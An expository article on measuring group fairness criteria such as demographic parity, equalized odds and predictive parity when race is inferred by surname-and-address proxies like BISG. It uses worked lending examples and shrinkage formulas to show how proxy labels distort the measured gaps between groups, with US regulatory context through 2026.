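# Group fairness criteria when the protected attribute is observed with error

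## The audit, the criteria and the proxy label

A group fairness criterion requires some rate produced by a decision rule, such as the share of applicants approved or the share of good borrowers turned away, to be equal across groups, which are usually defined by a protected attribute such as race or sex. A fairness audit estimates those rates from records and compares them. For each person, the auditor needs the decision, the outcome and the group. The group is often missing or wrong, and the auditor then relies on a guess based on surname and address, or on a label that someone else recorded. How much a wrong label distorts the audit depends on which people the criterion counts.

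### A lending example

Take a bank that uses a model to approve or reject loan applications. The decision is Ŷ, with Ŷ = 1 for an approval and Ŷ = 0 for a rejection. The outcome is Y, with Y = 1 for an applicant who repays (or would repay, given the loan) and Y = 0 for one who defaults or would default. The true group, A, is the group a person belongs to by the standard the audit cares about, which is usually self-identification. Suppose that 10,000 people apply, 8,000 from group *a* and 2,000 from group *b*, with these invented results:

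| | Repays (Y = 1) | Defaults (Y = 0) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group *a*, approved | 5,760 | 240 | 6,000 |
| Group *a*, rejected | 640 | 1,360 | 2,000 |
| Group *b*, approved | 720 | 80 | 800 |
| Group *b*, rejected | 480 | 720 | 1,200 |

Each group's two rows form a 2×2 table of decision against outcome. Every criterion below compares a ratio from one group's table with the same ratio from the other group's.

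Y is defined by whether an applicant would repay, but nobody observes whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019) define the outcome in the same hypothetical way in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*. The example assumes every Y is known and correct, so the only error under study is in the group label.

### The criteria

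Demographic parity requires equal approval rates: P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = b). The bank approves 75% of group *a* and 40% of group *b*, so it fails by 35 percentage points. This criterion does not depend on repayment.

Equal accuracy requires the decision to match the outcome equally often in each group: P(Ŷ = Y | A = a) = P(Ŷ = Y | A = b). Approving someone who defaults and rejecting someone who would repay count equally as mistakes. Here the model is right for 89% of group *a* and 72% of group *b*.

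Equalized odds requires two equalities. The first is that the groups have the same true positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, A), which is the approval rate among people who repay. This equality alone is called equal opportunity. The second is that the groups have the same false positive rate, P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, A), which is the approval rate among people who default. The bank approves 90% of the repayers in group *a* but only 60% of those in group *b*, and it approves 15% of the defaulters in group *a* but 10% of those in group *b*.

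The last two criteria condition on the decision instead of the outcome. The false discovery rate, P(Y = 0 | Ŷ = 1, A), is the share of positive decisions that are wrong, and false discovery rate parity requires it to be equal across groups. Among approved applicants, 4% in group *a* and 10% in group *b* default. The false omission rate, P(Y = 1 | Ŷ = 0, A), is the share of negative decisions that are wrong. Among rejected applicants, 32% in group *a* and 40% in group *b* would have repaid.

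(The false positive rate and the false discovery rate are easy to mix up, since both count approved defaulters. In group *a* there are 240 of them. Divide by the group's 1,600 defaulters and the result is the false positive rate, 15%; divide by its 6,000 approvals and it is the false discovery rate, 4%.)

Many authors work with the positive predictive value, the share of approved applicants who repay. It equals one minus the false discovery rate, and the negative predictive value equals one minus the false omission rate. Replacing either error rate with the matching predictive value changes the sign of the gap between groups but not its size. Kallus and colleagues interpret a gap in true positive rates as unequal opportunity for equally qualified people, and a gap in predictive values as an unequal "benefit of the doubt". They also note that exchanging Y and Ŷ turns the true positive rate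 into the positive predictive value, and vice versa.

Each of these rates has the form P(E | C, A = a), where C specifies which people the criterion applies to and E is the event the auditor counts among them.

| Criterion | C: who is looked at | E: what is counted | Group *a* | Group *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | Everyone | Ŷ = 1 | 75% | 40% |
| Equal accuracy | Everyone | Ŷ = Y | 89% | 72% |
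| Equalized odds, true positive half (equal opportunity) | Y = 1 | Ŷ = 1 | 90% | 60% |
| Equalized odds, false positive half | Y = 0 | Ŷ = 1 | 15% | 10% |
| False discovery rate parity | Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0 | 4% | 10% |
| False omission rate parity | Ŷ = 0 | Y = 1 | 32% | 40% |

In *De-Biasing the Bias*, a study of algorithms that support clinical decisions, Wastvedt, Snoke and colleagues (2024) use an equivalent form. They write each metric as the number of group members for whom both C and E hold, divided by the number for whom C holds. A wrong group label can therefore change both the numerator and the denominator. When labels are wrong, the rate in a labelled group is a weighted average of the true groups' rates, with weights that depend on C.

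### Why the true label is missing

In American consumer credit, the main reason is legal. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) prohibits discrimination in lending, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) implements it through Regulation B. Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.5 Rules concerning requests for information*, a creditor may not ask applicants about their race, sex, religion, color or national origin. This is meant to keep lenders from using these characteristics in their decisions, but it also makes it hard for them to check their own lending for discrimination.

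There are exceptions. Mortgage lenders covered by the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act generally have to collect applicants' race, ethnicity and sex. Any lender may ask for such information to self-test its compliance, provided it tells applicants that they need not answer. Small-business lenders will also have to collect data on owners under a CFPB rule that took effect on June 30, 2026, with a compliance date of January 1, 2028. But for credit cards, car loans and student loans, lenders normally have no record of race. Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2019) noted in *Fairness Under Unawareness* that card and auto lenders had to show that they did not discriminate by race, yet could not ask applicants their race.

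Even where it is legal to ask about a protected attribute, the records may be poor. Health plans lack race data for most of their members, according to Kallus and colleagues, because collection is expensive and people fear that their answers will be used against them. Wastvedt and colleagues treat self-report as the gold standard but add that it often has many gaps, which are not random. Administrative records can be worse, because some come from forms with too few options for people to describe themselves accurately and others come from third parties. Under Regulation B, a lender running a self-test must, where applicable, tell people who decline to answer that it will record certain information from "visual observation or surname". A column headed "race" may therefore contain many guesses, even in a data set that looks complete.

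The proxy label, Ã, is the label the auditor has, whatever its origin. People with the same proxy label form a proxy group.

### Inferring race from a name and an address

When there is no label to start from, US auditors usually infer one by Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG), which health researchers developed in 2008 and 2009. Its inputs are a surname *s* and a place of residence *g*, such as a census tract or ZIP code. Xin, Hooker and Huang (2026), in *How Proxy Race Distorts Regression-Based Fairness Audits*, give the formula for the probability that a person belongs to racial or ethnic group *r*:

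$$P(A=r \mid s, g) = \frac{P(A=r \mid s)\,P(g \mid A=r)}{\sum_{k} P(A=k \mid s)\,P(g \mid A=k)}$$

The first factor, P(A = r | s), is the share of people with that surname who belong to group *r*, and typically comes from Census tables of surnames. The second, P(g | A = r), is the share of group *r* that lives in place *g*, which differs from the share of the place's residents who belong to *r*. The denominator sums the same product over every group *k* so that the probabilities add up to one.

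Suppose 40% of the people with some surname belong to group *b* and 60% to group *a*, and a certain tract is home to 3 in every 10,000 members of group *b* and 1 in every 10,000 members of group *a*. Multiplying each group's share of the surname by its rate in the tract gives 0.4 × 3 = 1.2 for group *b* and 0.6 × 1 = 0.6 for group *a*. A person with that surname in that tract therefore has a two-in-three chance of belonging to group *b*.

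Bayes' rule on its own would call for P(g | A = r, s), the chance that a member of group *r* *with this surname* lives in the tract. No public table supplies that. BISG substitutes P(g | A = r), which is correct only if surname and place are independent given race:

$$P(g \mid A=r, s) = P(g \mid A=r)$$

Xin and colleagues call this assumption strong and often implausible. Relatives share surnames and tend to live near one another, which is enough to violate it.

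A later variant, Bayesian Improved First Name Surname Geocoding (BIFSG), multiplies in the share of group *r* with a given first name *f*:

$$P(A=r \mid s, f, g) = \frac{P(A=r \mid s)\,P(f \mid A=r)\,P(g \mid A=r)}{\sum_{k} P(A=k \mid s)\,P(f \mid A=k)\,P(g \mid A=k)}$$

It also assumes that, within a racial group, first name is independent of both surname and place: P(f | A = r, s, g) = P(f | A = r).

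Either method produces probabilities, which the auditor must then turn into labels. One common rule gives each person the most probable group. Another assigns a label only when a probability passes a cut-off, and drops everyone else from the audit. Both independence assumptions concern only names and addresses, so even when they hold, labelling errors can still be related to who gets a loan or who repays. This has caused documented biases in audits based on BISG.

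### Where the rules stand in late 2026

Regulators made BISG prominent. The CFPB used it in the analysis behind a $98 million settlement in 2013 with the auto lender Ally Bank over higher charges to minority borrowers. Related auto-lending cases followed until 2016. The legal theory behind such statistical comparisons is disparate impact, under which a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification.

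Regulation B no longer includes that theory. The CFPB's final rule, *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on July 21, 2026, and removed disparate-impact liability on the ground that ECOA covers only intentional discrimination. Fair housing groups and two analytics firms had sued in Washington in May, but Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reported that they did not ask for a preliminary injunction and that briefing runs until January 12, 2027. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second suit on October 29, according to Rouzer's (2026) announcement for the plaintiffs' lawyers, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. The new version applies to lenders unless a court sets the rule aside.

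Disparate-impact liability still exists under the Fair Housing Act and many state laws, according to Mondaq's *Regulation B Rulemaking Finalized* (2026). The Fair Housing Act matters mostly for home loans, where lenders generally collect applicants' race anyway. For credit cards and car loans, where auditors most need a proxy for race, the pressure to run this kind of audit now comes mainly from the states.

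Insurance regulators have been slower to adopt proxies than their drafts suggested. Colorado's Senate Bill 21-169, enacted in 2021, prohibits insurers from using outside consumer data, or models built on it, in ways that unfairly discriminate. A draft regulation of September 2023 would have required life insurers to infer applicants' race with BIFSG every year and test whether underwriting decisions and premiums differed by inferred race. The state has not adopted it. According to ResourcePro's *Colorado Amended Bulletin B-10.004*, the state reissued guidance on June 10, 2026 under which life, auto and health insurers need not describe any quantitative testing in their annual reports until testing rules exist. An amended regulation that the Colorado Division of Insurance put into effect on October 15, 2025 does impose governance requirements on all three types of insurer.

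New York gave insurers more discretion. In July 2024, the state's Department of Financial Services issued Insurance Circular Letter No. 7, which encourages insurers to measure whether their underwriting or pricing disproportionately affects a protected class. Xin and colleagues note that the letter prescribes no statistical method and does not expect insurers to collect new data on protected classes for this. Insurers may use the data they have, or class membership "reasonably inferred using accepted statistical methodologies".

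### Two directions of label error

"The labels are 80% accurate" can mean two quite different things, and mistakes about proxy audits mostly start here. Return to the 10,000 applicants and suppose that the labelling turns out like this:

| | Labelled *a* | Labelled *b* | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truly *a* | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Truly *b* | 400 | 1,600 | 2,000 |
| Total | 7,600 | 2,400 | 10,000 |

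The rows of the table give the label error rates, P(Ã | A), which are the chances that a member of a given true group receives each label. Members of group *a* get the right label 90% of the time and members of group *b* 80% of the time. The columns give the group composition, P(A | Ã), which is the share of each true group among people with a given label. Of the 2,400 people labelled *b*, only 1,600 (67%) belong to group *b*. The other third come from group *a*, even though the method mislabels only 10% of that group, because group *a* is four times as large as group *b*.

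Bayes' rule links the two directions:

$$P(A=b \mid \tilde{A}=b) = \frac{P(\tilde{A}=b \mid A=b)\,P(A=b)}{P(\tilde{A}=b \mid A=b)\,P(A=b) + P(\tilde{A}=b \mid A=a)\,P(A=a)}$$

The group sizes P(A) appear on the right, so the composition changes with the population even when the label error rates stay the same. With 5,000 applicants in each group and the same error rates, the people labelled *b* would be 4,000 members of *b* and 500 members of *a*, and the composition would rise from 67% to 89%. An auditor who borrows a composition figure from a study of another population assumes, usually without noticing, that the groups have the same relative sizes in both.

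Real data show the same split. Xin and colleagues applied BIFSG to 1.85 million North Carolina voters whose self-reported race was on file, and assigned each voter to the most probable group. Of the 433,825 Black voters, 280,480 (64.7%) were labelled Black. The method labelled 379,681 people Black in all, so 73.9% of that proxy group was Black. The order is reversed for White voters, of whom 91.0% were labelled correctly, while 86.1% of those labelled White were White. The 82,036 White voters labelled Black were under 7% of all White voters but almost 22% of everyone labelled Black.

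Xin and colleagues report the 73.9% and 86.1% as the method's "accuracy", but both figures describe the makeup of the groups it labels. Reading the first as the share of Black voters labelled correctly would imply that BIFSG misses 26% of them, when it misses 35%.

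## How a proxy group's rate averages the true groups' rates

In the lending example, a third of the 2,400 applicants labelled *b* belong to group *a*. Any rate the auditor computes for those 2,400 people therefore counts some of group *a*'s loans as group *b*'s. Basic probability and one assumption about who gets the wrong label determine how far this moves the rate.

### The mixing formula

As before, C (the conditioning event) picks out the people a criterion looks at, and E is what the auditor counts among them. Take everyone in proxy group *j* who falls under C and sort them by true group. By the law of total probability, the rate for the whole set is a sum over the true groups:

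$$P(E \mid C, \tilde{A}=j) = \sum_{a} P(A=a \mid C, \tilde{A}=j)\,P(E \mid C, A=a, \tilde{A}=j)$$

The first factor is the mixing weight of group *a*, its share of the proxy group within C. The weights add up to one. The second factor is the rate among members of group *a* labeled *j*.

The arithmetic so far holds for any labels, however inaccurate. But the second factor is not necessarily group *a*'s own rate, because the people a method mislabels may differ from the rest of their group. Suppose a method based on addresses labels members of group *a* as *b* mostly when they live in poorer neighbourhoods, where the bank approves a smaller share of applicants. Then the mislabelled members have a lower approval rate than group *a* as a whole.

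The independence condition rules this out. Within a true group and the conditioning event, the proxy label must carry no information about the rate:

$$P(E \mid C, A=a, \tilde{A}=j) = P(E \mid C, A=a)$$

Under this condition Ã drops out of the second factor, which leaves a weighted average of the true groups' rates:

$$P(E \mid C, \tilde{A}=j) = \sum_{a} P(A=a \mid C, \tilde{A}=j)\,P(E \mid C, A=a)$$

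Mozannar, Ohannessian and Srebro (2020), in *Fair Learning with Private Demographic Data*, derive this average for all the criteria listed earlier. In their setting, a randomiser protects privacy by releasing each person's true group with a fixed probability and otherwise releasing one of the other groups at random. The randomiser uses only the person's group, so the independence condition holds by design. It can fail, however, if the model takes the released label as an input, because the label then affects the decision directly. Mozannar and colleagues construct one such model that satisfies equalized odds for the true groups but not for the proxy groups, and another that does the reverse.

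For labels that come from names, addresses or other people's guesses, the condition is an empirical claim. For equalized odds, it requires the decision and the proxy label to be independent given the outcome and the true group. Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern (2019), in *Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information*, consider this fairly natural. They find it very plausible, for example, when an auditor predicts race from surnames and a lender predicts creditworthiness from income. That example depends on the auditor using only surnames. BISG also uses addresses, which are related to income.

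(Epidemiologists have their own name for the condition. They study how an exposure, such as smoking, relates to a disease, and they call errors in recording the exposure "non-differential" when these are equally likely for people with and without the disease.)

### What the weights depend on

Bayes' rule breaks each mixing weight into quantities that an auditor may know or be able to estimate:

$$P(A=a \mid C, \tilde{A}=j) = \frac{P(\tilde{A}=j \mid A=a, C)\,P(C \mid A=a)\,P(A=a)}{\sum_{k} P(\tilde{A}=j \mid A=k, C)\,P(C \mid A=k)\,P(A=k)}$$

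The numerator is the product of the label error rate within C, the frequency of C in group *a*, and the size of group *a*. If label errors within a true group are unrelated to C, the first factor is the ordinary label error rate, P(Ã = j | A = a).

That is a second assumption, about C itself, whereas the independence condition concerns E among the people in C. The stronger assumption that label errors within each true group are unrelated to the outcome and the decision taken together covers both for every criterion.

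Suppose the labelling in the lending example meets this stronger assumption. Group *b* makes up 20% of all applicants, 60% of its members repay, and 80% of those repayers are labelled *b*, so repayers from group *b* who are labelled *b* make up 9.6% of all applicants. Group *a* makes up 80% of applicants, 80% of its members repay, and 10% of those repayers are labelled *b*, which gives 6.4%. Among repayers labelled *b*, the weights are therefore 9.6 to 6.4, or 60% for group *b* and 40% for group *a*.

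Across all of proxy group *b*, the weights were 67% and 33%. The labels are the same in both cases, so group *a* has a larger weight among repayers only because its members repay more often.

The true positive rate for proxy group *b* is therefore 0.6 × 60% + 0.4 × 90% = 72%, well above group *b*'s own 60%. For repayers labelled *a*, the same steps give weights of 96% and 4% and a true positive rate of 88.8%, close to group *a*'s own 90%. The rate barely changes for the larger group because mislabelled people make up only a small share of the repayers in its proxy group.

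### Two groups: the gap shrinks by a fixed factor

With two groups, the averages lead to a simple rule for the gap. Within C, let α be the share of proxy group *b* that truly belongs to group *a*, and let β be the share of proxy group *a* that truly belongs to group *b*. Write r for a true group's rate and r̃ for a proxy group's rate:

$$\tilde{r}_a = (1-\beta)\,r_a + \beta\,r_b \qquad\qquad \tilde{r}_b = \alpha\,r_a + (1-\alpha)\,r_b$$

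Subtracting the second from the first gives

$$\tilde{r}_a - \tilde{r}_b = (1-\alpha-\beta)\,(r_a - r_b)$$

The number 1 − α − β is the shrinkage factor. For repayers in the lending example, α is 0.40 and β is 0.04, so the factor is 0.56. It shrinks the true gap of 30 percentage points to 16.8 points, which is the difference between the proxy groups' rates of 88.8% and 72%.

Group *b* makes up 1 − α of proxy group *b* and β of proxy group *a*, so the factor 1 − α − β is the difference between those shares. It equals one when the labels are perfect and zero when both proxy groups have the same makeup, as with random labels. It is negative only if the labels are worse than chance, in which case swapping them makes it positive.

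α and β are shares of the proxy groups, not label error rates, and work on noisy labels uses both. *Learning from Label Proportions* (2020), for example, defines its noise rates as the chance that the true label differs from a given observed one, which makes them shares like α and β. Menon, van Rooyen and colleagues (2015), in *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation*, start from the chance that a true label flips and give formulas for converting it into α and β. An auditor in the lending example who put the label error rates of 10% and 20% into the formula would get a factor of 0.70 instead of 0.56. Dividing the observed 16.8 points by 0.70 would then suggest a true gap of 24 points, when it is 30.

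A little algebra connects the two. Within C, let *s* be the share of group *b* that carries the label *b*, and *f* the share of group *a* that carries it. Let *p* be the fraction of people who truly belong to group *b*, and *q* the fraction labelled *b*. Then

$$1-\alpha-\beta = (s-f)\,\frac{p\,(1-p)}{q\,(1-q)}$$

The factor is thus positive whenever members of group *b* are more likely than members of group *a* to get the label *b*. It also depends on the groups' relative sizes, which matters a great deal for small minorities. Suppose a method mislabels 15% of each group. If the groups are equally large, the factor is 0.70. If group *b* makes up only 10% of the people in C, the factor falls to 0.37, because most of the people labelled *b* now come from group *a*. The measured gap is therefore 30% smaller than the true gap in the first case and 63% smaller in the second.

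The rule holds for differences between rates but not for their ratios. Some auditors divide one group's rate by the other's, and *Fair Classification with Noisy Protected Attributes* (2020) defines disparity this way. Under the independence condition, errors in group labels that are more accurate than chance also move the ratio toward one, but by an amount that depends on the rates themselves. In the lending example, the ratio of true positive rates is 60/90, or 0.67, for the true groups and 72/88.8, or 0.81, for the proxy groups. An auditor who flags ratios below 0.80 would flag the first ratio but not the second.

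### Parity survives, but tolerances do not

Each proxy group's rate is an average of the true groups' rates, so if the true rates are equal, the proxy rates are equal too. With two groups and a nonzero shrinkage factor, equal proxy rates also imply equal true rates. Mozannar and colleagues prove the equivalence for any number of groups under their randomiser, and for all the criteria considered here.

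This has limited use in practice because no real model has a gap of exactly zero, and a finite sample could not prove it if one did. Auditors accept gaps up to some tolerance, and a gap within that tolerance for the proxy groups may exceed it for the true groups. Awasthi and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which half of all group labels flip at random and any classifier appears perfectly fair. With fewer errors, a classifier still appears fairer than it is.

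Lamy, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Noise-tolerant fair classification*, worked out how to adjust the tolerance. They adopted an existing model of label noise called mutually contaminated learning, which treats each observed group as a blend of the two true groups:

$$\tilde{D}_b = (1-\alpha)\,D_b + \alpha\,D_a \qquad\qquad \tilde{D}_a = \beta\,D_b + (1-\beta)\,D_a$$

D is the joint distribution of people's features and outcomes. The blend has the independence condition built in, at least for a model that does not use the group label, because the members of group *a* who end up in proxy group *b* are distributed just like the rest of group *a*. For any tolerance τ, with α + β below one, their theorem states that

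$$|r_a - r_b| \le \tau \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad |\tilde{r}_a - \tilde{r}_b| \le \tau\,(1-\alpha-\beta)$$

The proof is the subtraction shown above, carried out on the average of any chosen loss instead of a rate. Lamy and colleagues prove the result for demographic parity and for equal opportunity. For equal opportunity, α and β have to be the shares among people with Y = 1, which they call α′ and β′. They also show how to get these from the overall shares:

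$$\alpha' = \frac{\alpha\,P(Y=1 \mid A=a)}{(1-\alpha)\,P(Y=1 \mid A=b) + \alpha\,P(Y=1 \mid A=a)}$$

In the lending example, the overall α is one third, and 80% of group *a* and 60% of group *b* repay. The formula gives α′ = 0.40, the same as the direct count.

The proxy gap needs a tighter tolerance than the true gap. A bank that wants to keep the true gap in true positive rates within 5 points should keep the proxy gap within 5 × 0.56 = 2.8 points. If the proxy gap reached 5 points, the true gap could be as large as 8.9 points.

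Lamy and colleagues tested the rule on COMPAS, a data set of 7,918 records from ProPublica that researchers use to predict reoffending. They flipped 15% of the race labels at random, trained classifiers under a demographic parity constraint, and measured the gap using the original labels. Classifiers trained on the noisy labels with an unadjusted tolerance violated the constraint by a wide margin. Tightening the tolerance brought the gap close to the target and reduced accuracy slightly. Cleaning the labels before training reduced accuracy considerably more.

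In a second test, on 3,738 law school records, they flipped 20% of the labels in one group and none in the other, and gave the method inexact estimates of that rate. The gap stayed close to the gap from clean labels as long as the estimate was reasonably accurate.

Lamy and colleagues created the label errors themselves, so the independence condition held by design in both tests. The results show that the rule works in training when its assumptions hold, but not whether the errors of a method like BISG meet those assumptions.

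The algebra was known before it was used in fairness. Menon and colleagues proved a matching result for balanced error, the average of a classifier's error rates on the two classes, and credited a special case to a 1998 paper by Blum and Mitchell. If we treat the bank's approval as a guess that the applicant belongs to group *a*, the gap in approval rates equals one minus twice the balanced error of that guess, so a rule for either quantity can be converted into a rule for the other.

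Zhu, Yao and colleagues (2022) bound the error caused by the shrinkage in *Weak Proxies are Sufficient and Preferable for Fairness with Missing Sensitive Attributes*. For two groups under the independence condition, they show that the proxy gap differs from the true gap by at most α + β times the true gap, and by exactly that amount when α + β is no more than one. They advise auditors to trust proxy results only when the proxy is good and the true gap is small. The condition that the true gap be small makes sense only for error measured in percentage points, because the error as a fraction of the true gap is α + β whatever the gap's size.

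Zhu and colleagues also give an example from COMPAS, with race predicted from last names. Some models had true disparities above 0.10 but proxy disparities of only 0.02. The proxies also ranked the models wrongly, making random forests look fairer than decision trees when the opposite was true. With two groups, shrinkage alone cannot explain that reversal. For demographic parity and equalized odds, the shrinkage factor depends on the labels, the groups and the outcomes but not on the model, so every model's gap shrinks in the same proportion and their ranking stays the same. A reversal must have another cause, such as sampling error, a third group, or label errors related to the decisions.

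A smaller gap is also harder to detect. If the groups' relative sizes and the spread of the data stay about the same, an auditor needs roughly three times as many records (1/0.56² ≈ 3.2) to detect a gap 0.56 times as large with the same statistical confidence.

### Three or more groups

With more than two groups, there is no single shrinkage factor. Each proxy group's rate is still an average of the true groups' rates, so it cannot be higher than the highest of them or lower than the lowest. The gap between the highest and lowest rates therefore cannot be larger among the proxy groups than among the true groups.

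The gap between two particular groups has no such protection, and it can even change sign. Suppose three groups have true approval rates of 50%, 40% and 10%. Proxy group 1 is 60% group 1 and 40% group 3, and proxy group 2 contains only members of group 2. Then:

$$\tilde{r}_1 = 0.6 \times 50\% + 0.4 \times 10\% = 34\% \qquad\qquad \tilde{r}_2 = 40\%$$

Group 1's true rate is 10 points higher than group 2's, but it appears to be 6 points lower, even though every label error satisfies the independence condition. The sign changes because members of group 3, which is not part of the comparison, are mislabeled as group 1 and lower its apparent rate.

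Averaging can also widen a gap. If proxy group 1 contains only members of group 1, but proxy group 2 is 60% group 2 and 40% group 3, proxy group 2's rate drops to 28%. The measured gap between groups 1 and 2 then grows from 10 points to 22.

The same pattern appears in epidemiology, where the European Food Safety Authority's *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies* describes non-differential errors as weakening an estimated effect, "with some exceptions". *Non-differential measurement error does not always bias diagnostic likelihood ratios* gives one exception, for an exposure with three levels. If errors occur only between levels 2 and 3, comparing either level with level 1 can overstate or understate the effect. Comparing levels 2 and 3 with each other always understates it, unless most labels are wrong.

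In the North Carolina voter data, grouping people by proxy label reverses the order of two groups' averages. Xin and colleagues matched the voters to average car insurance premiums by ZIP code, age and sex, and compared each racial group's average with that of White voters. By self-reported race, the excess was 2.53 for voters in the category "Others" and 2.04 for Asian voters. To isolate the effect of mixing, they replaced each person's premium with the average for that person's true group, which makes the independence condition hold exactly, and then regrouped everyone by BIFSG label. The excess fell to 1.33 for the Others group and 1.68 for the Asian group.

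The makeup of the proxy groups explains why. Only 20% of the people labelled Others had reported that category, and 35% were White voters, whose premiums were the lowest. Of those labelled Asian, 67% were Asian and only 7% were White. (With the actual premiums, the excess for Others was 2.93 and the original order came back, because the labelling errors were themselves related to premiums.)

Under the independence condition, wrong labels never increase the variance between groups, as long as each group counts in proportion to its size. Xin and colleagues prove that wrong labels reduce this variance if each group gains as many people as it loses and the errors between any two groups balance, but neither restriction is necessary. Under the independence condition, each proxy group's average is the expected true-group average given the label, and by the law of total variance, these expectations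 vary no more than the true groups' averages.

Equal proxy rates are also weaker evidence of equal true rates when there are three or more groups. Suppose a method cannot distinguish group 2 from group 3, so members of both have the same chance of getting any given label. If these two groups are equally large and have rates of 40% and 10%, and group 1 has a rate of 25%, every proxy group has a rate of exactly 25%. In general, equal proxy rates guarantee equal true rates only if the matrix of mixing weights, with a row for each proxy group and a column for each true group, is invertible. The randomiser of Mozannar and colleagues always produces an invertible matrix if its labels are informative at all, but a surname method may not.

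### An example population

The criteria differ in their mixing weights, and the easiest way to compare them is on one population with lopsided label errors like those of BIFSG in North Carolina. Take 10,000 loan applicants, 2,000 from group M and 8,000 from group N. The counts are invented:

| True group | Approved, repays (TP) | Rejected, would repay (FN) | Approved, defaults (FP) | Rejected, would default (TN) | Total |
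|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| M | 480 | 320 | 120 | 1,080 | 2,000 |
| N | 3,840 | 960 | 640 | 2,560 | 8,000 |

The abbreviations stand for true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives.

The proxy labels 75% of group M and 5% of group N as M. It does so independently of the outcome and the decision, which means that the same percentages apply in every column. Proxy group M therefore contains 0.75 × 480 = 360 true positives from group M and 0.05 × 3,840 = 192 from group N, or 552 in all. The other cells follow in the same way:

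| | TP | FN | FP | TN | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled M, truly M | 360 | 240 | 90 | 810 | 1,500 |
| Labelled M, truly N | 192 | 48 | 32 | 128 | 400 |
| **Proxy group M** | **552** | **288** | **122** | **938** | **1,900** |
| Labelled N, truly M | 120 | 80 | 30 | 270 | 500 |
| Labelled N, truly N | 3,648 | 912 | 608 | 2,432 | 7,600 |
| **Proxy group N** | **3,768** | **992** | **638** | **2,702** | **8,100** |

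An auditor sees only the two rows in bold. Members of group M make up 79% of proxy group M, but 65% of its true positives and 86% of its true negatives. Each criterion uses different columns, so group M's weight differs by criterion.

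## Demographic parity and equal accuracy

Demographic parity and equal accuracy apply to everyone in the audit, so C places no restriction and each mixing weight is P(A | Ã), the share of a proxy group that belongs to a given true group. In the example population, 1,500 of the 1,900 people labelled M belong to group M, so group M has a weight of 78.9% in that proxy group. Another 500 members of group M are among the 8,100 people labelled N, where the group's weight is 6.2%.

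### The two observed criteria

An auditor who compares approval rates between proxy groups is testing this equality, as long as the independence condition holds:

$$\sum_a P(A=a \mid \tilde{A}=M)\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a) = \sum_a P(A=a \mid \tilde{A}=N)\,P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=a)$$

For equal accuracy, the counted event E changes from "approved" to "decided correctly", and the weights stay as they were:

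$$\sum_a P(A=a \mid \tilde{A}=M)\,P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=a) = \sum_a P(A=a \mid \tilde{A}=N)\,P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=a)$$

Proxy group M's approval rate, for example, is 0.789 × 30% + 0.211 × 56% = 35.5%. The full results are:

| | Group M | Group N | True gap | Proxy group M | Proxy group N | Observed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved | 30% | 56% | 26 points | 35.5% | 54.4% | 18.9 points |
| Decided correctly | 78% | 80% | 2 points | 78.4% | 79.9% | 1.5 points |

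Group N makes up α = 400/1,900 ≈ 0.2105 of proxy group M, and group M makes up β = 500/8,100 ≈ 0.0617 of proxy group N. The shrinkage factor is 1 − α − β ≈ 0.728 in both rows.

In a footnote, Lamy and colleagues link demographic parity to equal accuracy. Their theorem for demographic parity covers the average of any loss, so it applies to error rates when the loss is one for each wrong decision and zero for each right one. The factor applies to any average taken over all applicants, provided the proxy label is unrelated to the averaged quantity within each true group. For example, 40% of group M and 60% of group N repay, and the 20-point gap appears as 14.6 points under the proxy label.

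### How group size changes the weights

The proxy gives the label M to 75% of group M and 5% of group N. A member of M is therefore 15 times as likely to get that label as a member of N, and Bayes' rule takes a simple form in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(A=M \mid \tilde{A}=M)}{P(A=N \mid \tilde{A}=M)} = \frac{0.75}{0.05} \times \frac{P(A=M)}{P(A=N)}$$

The label multiplies the odds of belonging to group M by 15, whatever the starting odds. When M is 20% of the population, the odds start at 1 to 4 and end at 15 to 4, which gives the 79% above. If M is 5% of the 10,000 applicants, the odds start at 1 to 19 and end at 15 to 19, so only 44% of proxy group M truly belongs to M.

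The proxy correctly classifies 375 of the 500 members of M and misclassifies 475 of the 9,500 members of N as M. The approval rate is 44.5% in proxy group M and 55.6% in proxy group N. The lender's true approval rates are still 30% for M and 56% for N, but the observed gap has fallen to 11.1 percentage points and the shrinkage factor to 0.43.

The table repeats the calculation for other sizes of group M. All rows have the same label error rates, the true gap is 26 points and the true ratio of approval rates is 0.54.

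| Group M's share of applicants | Share of proxy group M that is truly M | Shrinkage factor | Observed gap | Observed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 98% | 0.47 | 12.2 points | 0.71 |
| 50% | 94% | 0.73 | 19.0 points | 0.63 |
| 20% | 79% | 0.73 | 18.9 points | 0.65 |
| 10% | 63% | 0.60 | 15.5 points | 0.72 |
| 5% | 44% | 0.43 | 11.1 points | 0.80 |
| 1% | 13% | 0.13 | 3.4 points | 0.94 |

For this proxy, the factor peaks at 0.77, when M is about a third of the population, and falls toward zero as either group becomes rare. In the top row, the unreliable label is N instead of M. More than half of the people labelled N belong to M, while almost everyone labelled M is truly M.

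The proxy's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it measures the gap between the groups. When M falls from 20% of the population to 5%, accuracy rises from 91% to 94%, because group N is easier to label and makes up more of the population. But the gap measured with the proxy then understates the true gap by more.

*Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025) summarises Zhu and colleagues' bound as an error proportional to the proxy's error and to the true disparity. Here "the proxy's error" must mean α + β rather than the label error rates, because those rates are identical in the two populations, yet the measured gap falls short of the true gap by 27% in the 20% population and 57% in the 5% population.

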